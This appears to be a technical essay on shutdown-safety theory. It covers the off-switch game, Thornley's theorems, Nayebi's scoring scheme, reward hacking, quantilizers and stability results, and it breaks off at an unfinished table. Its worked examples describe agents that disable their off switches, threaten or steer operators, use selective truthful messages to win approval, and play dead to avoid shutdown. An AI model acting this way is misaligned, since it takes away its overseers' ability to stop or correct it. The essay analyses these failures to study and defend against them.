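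For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, switching off scores 0, and waiting scores 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot keeps its off switch because the human knows whether the action is good and presses the switch only if it's bad. If she pressed it at random, waiting would score between acting and switching off, so it couldn't beat the better of the two.

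When the human can make mistakes, the robot waits only if it is uncertain enough about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) calculate how uncertain the robot must be. They assume that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and that the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. The robot then waits if *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*.

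With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, the limit is 8 when *β* is 1, so the robot waits. When *β* is 2, the limit is 4 and the robot acts without waiting for her, even though she would approve an action worth 5 about 92 per cent of the time.

### Where steering her decision belongs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the robot's three moves to stand for categories of action that a real robot could take. The first category contains everything that prevents the human from switching the robot off, "by whatever means". They also intend the game to represent more complicated situations, including ones with deception and physical coercion.

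Suppose the robot tells the human what it would like to do and waits for her reply, but words the request so that she is certain to agree. We can call this steered waiting. It looks like waiting because the robot asks and she answers, but it has the same effect as acting because the robot goes ahead whether the action is good or bad. It counts as acting under the phrase "by whatever means", and also under the payoffs, since the theorem's version of waiting requires her answer to depend on *U*.

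If the human is rational, it doesn't matter how we classify steering. Waiting always yields the better of *U* and 0, so steering can't improve on it. The theorem therefore holds for any number of extra options, provided they only affect whether this one action goes ahead and bring no other benefit. The classification matters when the human makes mistakes and a designer adds a penalty for acting.

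### Two cases

Suppose the human always presses the switch when the action is bad, but also presses it by mistake in 5 per cent of cases where the action is good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for separate error rates of this kind. Suppose also that steering reduces the outcome's value by 0.1, and that the action is worth +10 or −20 as before.

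| Option | Good with probability 0.6 | Good with probability 0.99 | Probability 0.99, penalty of 5 on acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Wait | 5.7 | 9.405 | 9.405 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered waiting | −2.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

In the first case, the robot waits, and adding steered waiting to its options changes nothing, because the robot has too much to lose by going ahead with a bad action.

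In the second case, the robot is nearly sure that the action is good, so its expected score would fall more from her mistakes than it would rise from her judgement. By acting without her, it expects to gain 0.495 from good actions that she would have stopped and to lose 0.2 from bad ones, so it acts. A designer might respond by penalizing acting by 5 points. Among the original three moves, waiting is now best, and a proof of this would be correct. But the robot can also steer her, which scores higher still, at 9.6. The penalty has therefore moved it from acting, in the first row of the table, to steering her, in the last, and she has no more control than before.

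Besides steering, the game leaves out any source of information about *U* other than the human's decision, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Suppose doing this lowers its score by 0.1 but lets it find out for certain whether the action is good. In the first case, the robot then scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 = 5.9, compared with 5.7 for waiting. So it now disables its switch, even though it had nothing to gain from steering.

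An extra option can also help. If the robot could run the same test with the switch still working and show her the result, she would make no mistakes. This option would also score 5.9, so a small difference in the resources each option uses would decide whether the robot disabled the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave extra options for future work. They did vary the number of actions the robot could propose or carry out, and found that with more actions, the designers had to give up more value to give the robot the same incentive to wait. But those actions were different jobs, not different ways around the switch.

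Later models have changed the option set. The robot in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has four actions, including blocking its own shutdown and causing it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets an AI act or ask for oversight in many different states. The off-switch game is a special case of this model with three states, in which the human always checks a request and can only permit the action or shut the AI down. In a real system, the human might also ask a question, and answering would give the AI another opportunity to steer her.

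### When the robot is confident and wrong

The probability of 0.99 is the robot's own estimate. If the true figure is 0.6, steered waiting yields −2.1 on average, while ordinary waiting would have yielded 5.7. Steering also hides the error, because she agrees every time. Without steering, she would press the switch about 6 per cent of the time if the estimate were right, but 43 per cent of the time if the true figure were 0.6. The robot would then soon have evidence that its estimate was wrong.

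Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that mistakes of this kind are likely, and that an off switch is needed most when the designers have made such a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, the robot can make a safe choice worth 1 to the human, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error that leads the robot to count the −50 as +54. If they have, the robot makes the risky choice whatever the human recommends. The error and the bad outcome occur together 5 per cent of the time, which gives an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, more than the human can gain from the other 95 per cent.

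Giving the robot an off switch doesn't help if the faulty version can ignore it. Carey therefore considers a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can recommend the safe choice and order a shutdown if the robot makes the risky choice, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.9. Carey then adds one more option, a path that avoids the only state in which the shutdown command works. The faulty robot takes it, and her expected payoff is negative again, so hard-coding solved the problem only for the smaller set of options.

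This limits what the theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can offer as a safeguard, but doesn't refute it, since the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that people can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore. The module should work even if the designers have misspecified the robot's prior beliefs, rewards or available actions.

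### What the human can see

Even a rational human with a well-designed robot may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the three moves but lets each player see only part of the situation. In its example, an AI wants to run code that deletes some files. The human knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

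| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, she does best to approve only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. If it runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best policy for both of them has the AI sometimes bypass her, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

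Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can tell the human everything it has observed can always wait without losing anything. But if it can choose from only a limited set of messages, in some games adding one more to the set takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Its preferences haven't changed, but the extra message lets the two coordinate on a better plan that involves less waiting.

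An AI may also have a reason to keep the human less informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that share the human's goals exactly. An assistant interferes with the human's observations, in the paper's sense, if it shows her less than it could have shown her by another action with the same effects on the world. Such an assistant may interfere if she makes more mistakes with complete information, because hiding some of it makes her decision easier.

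Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows how the assistant chooses what to show her can still form accurate probabilities, although she will be less certain. Steered waiting is similar to this behaviour. In the second case above, the robot steers her because it expects her to make mistakes, and it estimates that doing so benefits her.

### When a safe result carries over

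For a set of patches to be sufficient, every harmful option must score less than the best acceptable one. A proof over a modelled option set *M* checks this only for the harmful options in *M*. Suppose the agent's best option in *M* is a safe one, *m*. Its choice from the full option set will also be safe if every harmful option outside *M* scores less than *m*. If one of them scores more, the agent will not choose *m*, and its choice will be safe only if a safe option outside *M* scores higher still.

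A proof that an agent is dangerous is easier to extend to a larger option set than a proof that it is safe. To prove that an agent won't leave its shutdown switch alone, we only need to show that it prefers disabling the switch, and discovering more options doesn't change that preference. To prove that an agent will leave its switch alone, we have to show that it prefers this to every other option, and a single omitted option can make the conclusion false.

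The first kind of proof is also limited. The agent's best option overall might be harmless, such as asking the operator to postpone the shutdown by an hour. The scores in the model may also be wrong. If disabling a real switch takes more work than the model assumes, the agent may prefer to leave it alone.

Both arguments assume that new options don't change how the agent ranks the old ones, which Thornley calls Option Set Independence. An agent that maximizes a fixed utility satisfies this assumption, but agents that follow some other plausible rules don't. Suppose an agent never takes the most drastic option available. If it can only disable its switch or leave it alone, it leaves the switch alone. If it then learns how to wipe the whole server, disabling the switch is no longer the most drastic option, so the agent may disable it even though it won't wipe the server.

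A proof can still cover thousands of options with three moves if each move stands for a class of options and the proof uses the right score for each class. For a harmful class, that has to be at least the score of its highest-scoring member. In the second case above, the class of acts that bypass the human contained both disabling the switch, which scored 4.7 after the penalty, and steered waiting, which scored 9.6. A proof that used 4.7 for the whole class would be wrong, whereas one that used 9.6 would correctly find that waiting wasn't best.

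The robot itself can also group actions badly. Carey imagines a robot that treats a better action and a worse one as the same. It watches the human take the better action many times and predicts her choices perfectly, so a check on its accuracy finds nothing wrong. But when it acts, it always takes the worse action. If the better action were shutting down, the robot could indefinitely ignore orders to stop.

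An option's score can also depend on what other agents do. Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems face a cyber threat. With the other system off, each gets 5 from waiting for its human and 4 from acting, so each would wait. If the other system acts, waiting yields 2 and acting yields 3. Each would get 6 if both waited, but if each expects the other to act, both act and get 3. A proof that each system waits when the other is off is correct, but it establishes little about how the two behave when both are on, even though neither has gained a new option.

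### Thornley's First Theorem

Thornley's First Theorem is a proof of danger for an agent with three available actions, called Leave, Prevent and Cause. The actions affect only the probability that the shutdown button is pressed, which is lower under Prevent than under Leave and higher under Cause. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will choose Prevent, and one that prefers a press will choose Cause.

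The proof has three main steps:

1. The agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows. A press is therefore equally good or bad after any of the three actions, and so is no press.
2. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, so it treats each action as a gamble between a press and no press.
3. It prefers gambles that give a better chance of the result it prefers. If it prefers no press, the best gamble is Prevent.

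The proof also uses Option Set Independence, the Third Theorem's transitivity condition (if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and a condition that moving probability between equally good results makes no difference.

Suppose the record-copying agent copies 10,000 records if nobody presses the button and 5,000 if somebody does. The chance of a press is 10 per cent after Prevent, 30 per cent after Leave and 90 per cent after Cause. The expected totals are 9,500, 8,500 and 5,500, so the agent chooses Prevent.

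Suppose the agent gains a fourth action, which is to tell the operator honestly that stopping now would leave a file half-written. This reduces the chance of a press to 8 per cent and scores 9,600, so the agent explains instead of choosing Prevent. If it can also threaten her and reduce the chance to 5 per cent, the threat scores 9,750 and the agent chooses that. It never goes back to Leave, because Prevent is still available and scores higher. Adding actions therefore doesn't change the agent's preference for Prevent over Leave, but the prediction that it will choose Prevent holds only for the original three actions.

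The theorem doesn't cover agents with no preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that such agents are rare among those with complete preferences. Suppose an agent with complete preferences prefers more facts to fewer in runs of equal length. It compares six short runs with six long ones, with one run of each length for each number of facts from zero to five. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs.

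Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it describes the situation people worry about, in which someone has asked the agent to stop. He adds a step in which a human may make a request before the agent chooses among the three actions. A request affects the argument in two ways.

First, the request changes what the agent believes. Suppose the agent counts a corrupted database as a loss of 100,000 records. If it thinks carrying on has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the database, carrying on is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 100,000 = 8,900, more than the 5,000 it gets by stopping. If the request raises its estimate to 10 per cent, carrying on is worth −1,000. The theorem still applies, but the agent now prefers that the button be pressed, so it chooses Cause. Thorstad sees no harm in an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

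Second, if the agent respects people's wishes as Thorstad's dog does, a request ends its indifference to having manipulated the button, so one of the theorem's conditions fails.

These are good reasons not to read the theorem as a prediction about every agent that has received a request. However, Thorstad's model also leaves out an option. The human moves first, so the agent can't stop her from making the request. A dog that drops things when told to may still learn to eat them out of sight, where nobody will tell it to drop them. Thorstad's statement of the problem requires that the agent not prevent requests, but his enlarged model doesn't test for this.

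An agent that treats requests as warnings has some reason not to prevent them, because they give it useful information. But an agent that only dislikes disobeying might prefer not to receive requests at all, unless it also considers it disrespectful to hide things from the operator.

### Nayebi's five-part score

Nayebi sets out to prove the opposite kind of result, that an assistant will cooperate. In the main theorem, the assistant plays the partially observable game of Garber and colleagues and can send a message with its move. It maximizes a weighted sum of five scores. The example weights below satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.5.

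| Score | How it works | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 4 |
| Switch access | 0 if the chance that the switch works is unchanged, otherwise down to −1 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence is true, otherwise −1 | 2 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of chosen measures is unchanged, otherwise down to −1 | 1 |
| Task | Between −10 and +10 | 0.01 |

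The assistant gains 8 points for deference by waiting instead of acting. It could lose at most 4 + 1 + 0.2 = 5.2 points on truthfulness, impact and the task combined, and waiting never lowers its score for switch access, so it always waits. Similar comparisons show that it tells no lies and keeps its impact as low as possible, and that it tries to do the task well only once those conditions are met.

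This improves considerably on the off-switch game. The assistant waits no matter how sure it is that the action is good or how often the human makes mistakes, so the robot that acted without her in the second case would now wait. Carey's worry about faulty rewards still applies to the four safety scores, but a mistake in the task score can no longer make the assistant bypass her.

The theorem's reasoning also applies to moves missing from its short menu. Nayebi doesn't make this argument, but it follows from the definitions. A move other than waiting, acting or switching off gets 0 for deference. With the example weights, its total can't exceed 2 + 0.1 = 2.1, while waiting with a true, low-impact message scores at least 4 + 2 − 0.1 = 5.9. So the deference score works like an allowlist containing only waiting. Any move that doesn't count as waiting loses, including moves nobody has thought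 of, as long as a true, low-impact message is available. In the multi-round version, Nayebi allows any finite set of commands if the designers define the scores for all of them.

The remaining options are all ways of waiting, and they differ in what the assistant tells the human. A message must pass the safety scores, including the low-impact score that Nayebi relies on to deal with misleading omissions. Of the messages that pass, the assistant sends the one with the highest expected task score, given how the human is likely to respond. When her approval raises the task score, the assistant in effect chooses the most persuasive message.

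We can use an example to check whether a selective message can pass all four safety scores, although Nayebi's paper contains no such calculation. Suppose the assistant wants to use a fast method of importing records. The method saves two hours and has passed a speed test, but it will erase the dates from one record in 50. The assistant's task score counts imported records and ignores dates, so it gives 8 points if she approves and 0 if she refuses. The low-impact score measures only whether the switch still works, a measure Nayebi suggests.

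| | False: "no data will be lost" | True: mentions only the time saved and the test | True: also mentions the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she approves | 99% | 95% | 20% |
| Deference | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Switch access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Low impact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected task score | 7.92 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Weighted total | 2.08 | 6.08 | 6.02 |

The assistant rejects the lie and sends the selective message. It has waited, kept the switch working and said nothing false, so it gets the maximum on every safety score. The task has only a tiny weight, but it still decides between the two true messages because they are tied on everything else.

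The designers could add a measure of how many records have correct dates and give the low-impact score more weight. The selective message would then lose points, since it would probably lead to missing dates. But the designers would have to think of dates first, so the guarantee would depend on another list being complete. An import that corrected wrong dates would also lose points, just as repairing a faulty switch does, so the assistant would have a reason to persuade her not to approve it.

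The selective message is harmful here because the task score is wrong about dates. If the score matched what she wanted, the assistant would gain by leaving things out only when the full truth would lead her to a worse decision. That would still be manipulation of a sort, but she would be better off for it. But a shutdown switch is meant for cases where the designers got the task wrong, and in those cases the message that scores best may keep her from pressing the switch.

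Nayebi also proves that the assistant benefits the human on average if she is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, which here requires her to judge by what she has observed, the message she has received and how the assistant chooses its messages. Someone who knew the assistant always left out bad news would treat its silence about data loss as a warning, and might refuse. The result therefore holds for a person who interprets omissions correctly, which is hard for an operator who has just read a truthful and reassuring report.

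Another theorem shows that if an assistant has learned the five scores imperfectly, its probability of failure is at most a constant times the total error, which combines errors in the learned scores and in planning. With the example weights, the constant is about 4, so if the total error is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 4 per cent. Nayebi counts three things as failures: moving without waiting, telling a lie, and losing points for impact. The message about the fast import is none of these, so the assistant could send a similar message every day and its failure rate would still be zero.

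## Guarantees that cover options nobody listed

An AI that chooses safely from a short list of options will still choose safely from all its options only if no harmful unlisted option scores higher. To prove this without listing the other options, we need some fact that holds for all of them. Thornley's same-length preferences provide such a fact for options that have some drawback and whose only benefit is delaying shutdown. Broader guarantees exist, but a negative result limits what they can establish.

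### Why a proxy that is safe for a short menu may not stay safe

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They call two rewards *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value. A pair is always unhackable if the two rewards are equivalent or if one is trivial. Neither case helps a designer much, because an equivalent proxy requires her to have ranked every policy correctly, and a trivial one gives the agent no reason to prefer any policy over another.

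Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, some other unhackable proxy always exists. If the agent can also choose at random, with any probabilities, no such proxy exists. The following rewards show how this can happen.

| Option | Value to the operator | Value by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 10 |
| Slow the switch down | 4 | 0 |
| Disable the switch | 0 | 0 |

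Among these three options, the proxy never reverses the operator's ranking, but it does not distinguish slowing the switch from disabling it. Suppose the agent leaves the switch alone 20 per cent of the time and disables it otherwise. This policy is worth 2 by either standard. The proxy ranks it above slowing the switch, while the operator ranks it below, so the pair is now hackable, although the agent has discovered nothing new.

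The general proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in the agent's action probabilities raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because it still leaves room for such changes.

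*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the theorem about finite sets. If there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, a non-trivial proxy must either rank them in the same order, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverse the order, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. The theorem therefore requires that the policies' frequencies don't all lie on one line.

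A proof that covers only a few policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is unhackable over a set of two policies, the best one under that reward and a reference policy. The repaired reward therefore can't rank the first policy above the reference when the first is actually worse. The proof doesn't establish how the repaired reward ranks any other policy.

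In the table, an agent that maximizes the proxy still leaves the switch alone, whether or not it can choose randomly, even though the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". The theorem rules out a useful proxy that never misranks any policy, but designers may still be able to prove that the result will be good enough, or that harm will be rare.

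### Sharing the output

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) proves a guarantee of this weaker kind for an employer who knows only some of the actions a worker can take. The employer sees how much he produces but not what he does, so she pays him according to his output, and never less than zero. He chooses the action with the highest expected pay after subtracting the cost of his effort.

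Suppose she knows of one action that produces 100 on average and costs him 20, and she offers him half of what he produces. Her guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The known action gives him 50 − 20 = 30, so he will choose another only if it gives him at least 30.
2. His cost can't be negative, so his expected pay for whatever he chooses is at least 30.
3. She keeps as much as she pays him, so she also gets at least 30.

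The argument does not depend on what the other actions are. If his share is *α*, and *V* is what he can get from the actions she knows about, she is guaranteed *V*(1 − *α*)/*α*. In the example, the best share is about 45 per cent, which guarantees her about 30.6.

A fixed bonus can do much worse. Suppose she pays 50 for any output of at least 60, and he finds a shortcut that produces exactly 60 at no cost. He takes it, and she keeps only 10. With an equal split, the shortcut would give him 30, which is no more than he would get from the work she had in mind.

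Carroll proves that no other contract has a better guarantee than the best fixed share. In the main step, Carroll takes any contract and plots the worker's expected pay against his expected output for everything he might do. The employer's worst case is a point on the edge of the area of possible points, and a straight line through it has the whole area on one side. If the employer uses this line as her contract, it never pays the worker less than the old one did, and her worst case is no worse. The line may include a fixed payment, but she can drop it without changing the worker's incentives.

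*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) interprets the theorem as meaning that any unknown action that benefits the worker also benefits the employer. This is true if "benefits" refers to his pay, but not if it refers to what he has left after costs. If the shortcut produced 61, he would gain half a point by taking it, while her profit would fall from 50 to 30.5, a loss that the contract limits but does not prevent.

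Later work changes some of Carroll's assumptions. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that an employer can usually guarantee herself more by choosing the worker's share at random, if she counts her average profit in the worst case. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) allows for workers who don't find their best action, which matters for AI because training often stops short of the best policy. In the example, if the worker's choice could fall 5 points short of his best, an equal split would still guarantee the employer 25.

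Two other results assume that the employer starts with a complete list of actions, though they are easy to mistake for extensions to unknown actions. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a version in which the employer knows every action's cost and average result but not how widely its results vary. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) also assumes known averages, and fixed shares again give the best worst case.

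Applying Carroll's theorem to AI is an analogy. An AI system could earn points in proportion to its output and lose points for computing time, but the operator must measure what she really values. If the system can fake an output of 100 without using any computing time, it earns 50 points instead of 30, and she gets no real output.

Carroll also sets the lowest possible output at zero. Suppose instead that a free gamble is equally likely to produce 200 or destroy 1,000, and that pay can't go below zero. The worker expects to earn 50 from the gamble, so he takes it, and the employer loses 450 on average.

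Even an accurate measure of output may not protect the off switch. If the record-copying agent disables its switch and copies more records, its operator gets more records too, so the guarantee holds even though she can no longer stop the agent. To prevent this, the output would have to include her ability to stop it, which she would then need to measure reliably.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) applies worst-case reasoning to AI more directly. It studies what information a designer should give a system that may be aligned or misaligned. More information may help her if the system is aligned and harm her if it isn't, so she weights the best and worst outcomes by how likely she thinks each case is. This approach limits the information the system has and doesn't depend on rewarding it correctly.

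### Choosing at random from the better ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, who devised causal indifference, also proposed an alternative to maximizing called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The designers start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, such as a person's. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, weighted by their base probabilities.

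Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely ordinary plans and one of them resists shutdown. A maximizer that scores this plan highest will certainly choose it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses among the top 100 plans, so it picks the harmful one at most once in 100 cases. In general:

1. The quantilizer spreads its choices over a fraction *q* of ordinary behaviour, so each action becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as before.
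2. Adding up the actions that resist shutdown gives the same limit for all of them together, whatever routes they use.
3. If harm is never negative, expected harm is also at most 1/*q* times its ordinary level.

| *q* | Plans it chooses among | Greatest chance of resisting shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
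| 0.0001 | 1 | Certain |

The designers need to know how often ordinary plans resist shutdown, but not how. A smaller *q* usually improves performance, so they will be tempted to keep lowering it. *Embedded Agency* warns that this can appear to work until the system suddenly fails. For example, at *q* = 0.001, nine out of ten tests could go well even in the worst case.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the assumption that harm is never negative. If 90 per cent of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the rest have a hidden harm of 9, the average is zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 might choose only from the harmful actions and cause a harm of 9 every time. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, there is no guarantee. The limit on overall harm may therefore fail, but the limit on shutdown resistance still holds,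 because a plan's chance of resisting can't be negative.

Carey also tested approximate quantilizers in three games with flawed scores. In all three, they did better than agents that maximized the score. One quantilizer did much better than plain imitation at making a simulated figure hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers used neural networks that learned from a limited number of recorded games, and they only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem.

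Quantilizing can also help when measurements are faked, a case where Carroll's guarantee fails. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), the agent picks at random among states whose measured reward is high enough. Suppose 100 states have a measured reward of at least 0.9, and at most 10 of these measurements are false and hide a true reward of zero. The average true reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximizer might choose a state with a false measurement and get zero true reward. The designers have to limit the number of false measurements but don't need to know which ones are false. The guarantee can be much weaker when the agent can't easily stay in a state it has chosen.

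A simpler method is to draw *n* samples from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. An action can then be at most *n* times as likely as in the original model, so choosing the best of 100 gives the same limit as *q* = 0.01. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how true quality changes as *n* grows. Under their assumptions, it either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, the best *n* is at the peak. Beyond that, the method increasingly picks answers whose scores overstate their quality.

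*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Choosing partly at random among 75 candidates, while favouring high scores, raised safe task completion at some settings by about 8 or 9 percentage points from the 43.8 per cent achieved without selection. But very random selection lost most of this gain, and no single setting was best for every type of scoring error.

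### What counts as ordinary behaviour

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution allows. If that distribution comes from a model trained to imitate people, the guarantee depends on what the model does, even where it differs from what people do. Suppose people never disable the stop program, but the model gives this a 1 in 500 chance in an unfamiliar situation. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer could have up to a 1 in 5 chance of disabling it.

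Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this weakness can be severe for a related method, which penalizes an agent for departing from a model that imitates trusted people. In an unprecedented situation, even an ideal imitator can't rule out actions those people would never take, especially simple ones. So the agent can get nearly the maximum reward while departing only a little from the imitator. Even with a huge amount of training data, the agent could in principle wait for a simple event that had never happened before and then do this. They found a milder version of the problem when they tested a language model.

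Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, such as the one in Cohen and Hutter's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the remaining probability to ask. For example, if it assigns a probability of 0.7 to copying the next record and zero to every other action, it asks the person what to do 30 per cent of the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that if an event would be unlikely with the person acting throughout, its probability is also limited when the imitator acts. The ideal version takes too much computation to build, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their suggestion.

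The designers also have to choose the right people and situations to imitate. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that prompting a language model to act like a very capable agent may make it more likely to imitate a misaligned one. It adds that quantilizing a language model gains little compared with using a larger model. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one contributor said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

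A base distribution can also be too broad. The analysis of power-seeking in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over all outcomes. If most of those outcomes involve staying on, resistance to shutdown is already common before the quantilizer ranks anything.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. If each decision independently has a 1 in 100 chance of resisting shutdown, the chance of at least one failure in 100 decisions is about 63 per cent. For ordinary behaviour with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time, it is about 1 per cent.

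The risk is greater when a plan combines several unusual steps. Suppose a route needs three steps that people take independently, each with probability 1 in 1,000, so they complete it once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with *q* = 0.01 could take each with probability 1 in 10 and complete the route once in 1,000 attempts, a million times as often. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the policy, but relies on costs being independent.

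A quantilizer might also hand its work to a maximizer. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is rare in the base distribution. But people routinely run optimization software, so the designers can't assume that all such delegation is rare. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that quantilize.

### Carrying good behaviour into a similar setting

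Designers may instead know that an agent accepts shutdown in a setting they have tested and hope it will do so elsewhere. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove a theorem about when it will in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They treat shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. A setting counts as safe if every policy whose value is within *ε* of the best possible reaches shutdown in at most *N* steps on average.

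The theorem says that if a second setting is similar enough, every policy within *ε*/2 of the best value there shuts down in at most *N* + 1 steps on average. This covers all near-optimal policies, however they work. To measure similarity, Gunter and colleagues first define the distance between a state *s* in one setting and a state *t* in the other:

*d*(*s*, *t*) = max over actions *a* of [*c<sub>R</sub>* × difference in reward + *c<sub>T</sub>* × distance between the next states].

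The weights *c<sub>R</sub>* and *c<sub>T</sub>* add up to 1. If the next states are uncertain, the distance between their distributions is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one into the other. We then match every state with its closest counterpart in the other setting. The distance between the settings is the largest distance between any state and its counterpart.

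A newly discovered option usually makes two settings less similar. Suppose that in the tested setting, every action in the working state earns 1 point and leads to shutdown, after which the agent earns nothing. In the new setting, one action leads to a state where the agent earns 1 point per step forever. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the distance *d* between earning forever and being off satisfies *d* = 0.1 + 0.9*d*, so *d* = 1. The closest counterpart of the new state is the old working state, which earns the same point now but leads to shutdown. The distance between these states is 0.9, so the two settings are 0.9 apart, out of a maximum of 1.

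The theorem rightly doesn't apply here, because the best policy in the new setting never shuts down. But the designers can calculate this distance only if they know what the new action does. The formula also assumes that both settings have the same actions, so to compare them we had to treat the new action as if it already existed in the old setting and led to shutdown like the others. An option that barely changes rewards and next states can keep the settings similar, but a reliable way around the switch changes them a lot.

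Even a tiny change to the setting can break the theorem's guarantee if the agent can play dead. Gunter and colleagues construct a state that is almost identical to shutdown but gives the agent a small chance of waking up at each step. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the agent stays there for about 1,000 steps on average and then returns to work. The measure puts this state very close to true shutdown, yet near-optimal agents that enter it never shut down for good. The theorem therefore requires that no other state in the new setting comes too close to shutdown, and designers have to check that this holds for a whole class of options they haven't listed.

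The definition of safety is also weak, because an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still meet it. If we give any agent a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of shutting down at each step, it will stop within a million steps on average, which is little help to an operator who wants it to stop now. Gunter and colleagues also warn that the permitted difference between settings may be extremely small.

Their second theorem applies to a fixed policy, such as a trained language model. It limits how quickly the chance of not shutting down can rise as the model's inputs, or their consequences, change slightly. The actions here are tokens, so a new way around the switch appears as unfamiliar text in the model's input, or as familiar output with different consequences, rather than as a new action. The theorem is useful if these changes are small, but a message that reveals a working password may be unlike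 anything in the tests.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an explicit formula for a similar comparison. Suppose two settings have the same rewards, between 0 and 1 per step, and for every state and action the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most 0.01. If the agent looks about 11 steps ahead, and leaving the switch alone beats every route by more than 1 point in the tested setting, then no route can beat it by more than 1 point in the new one. For the same guarantee when the agent looks about 101 steps ahead, the probabilities must differ by at most 0.0001. The formula covers every policy, but again only if the limit holds for every action, including those whose effects nobody has considered.

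### What takes the place of the list

| Approach | What replaces the list | What the designers have to establish |
|---|---|---|
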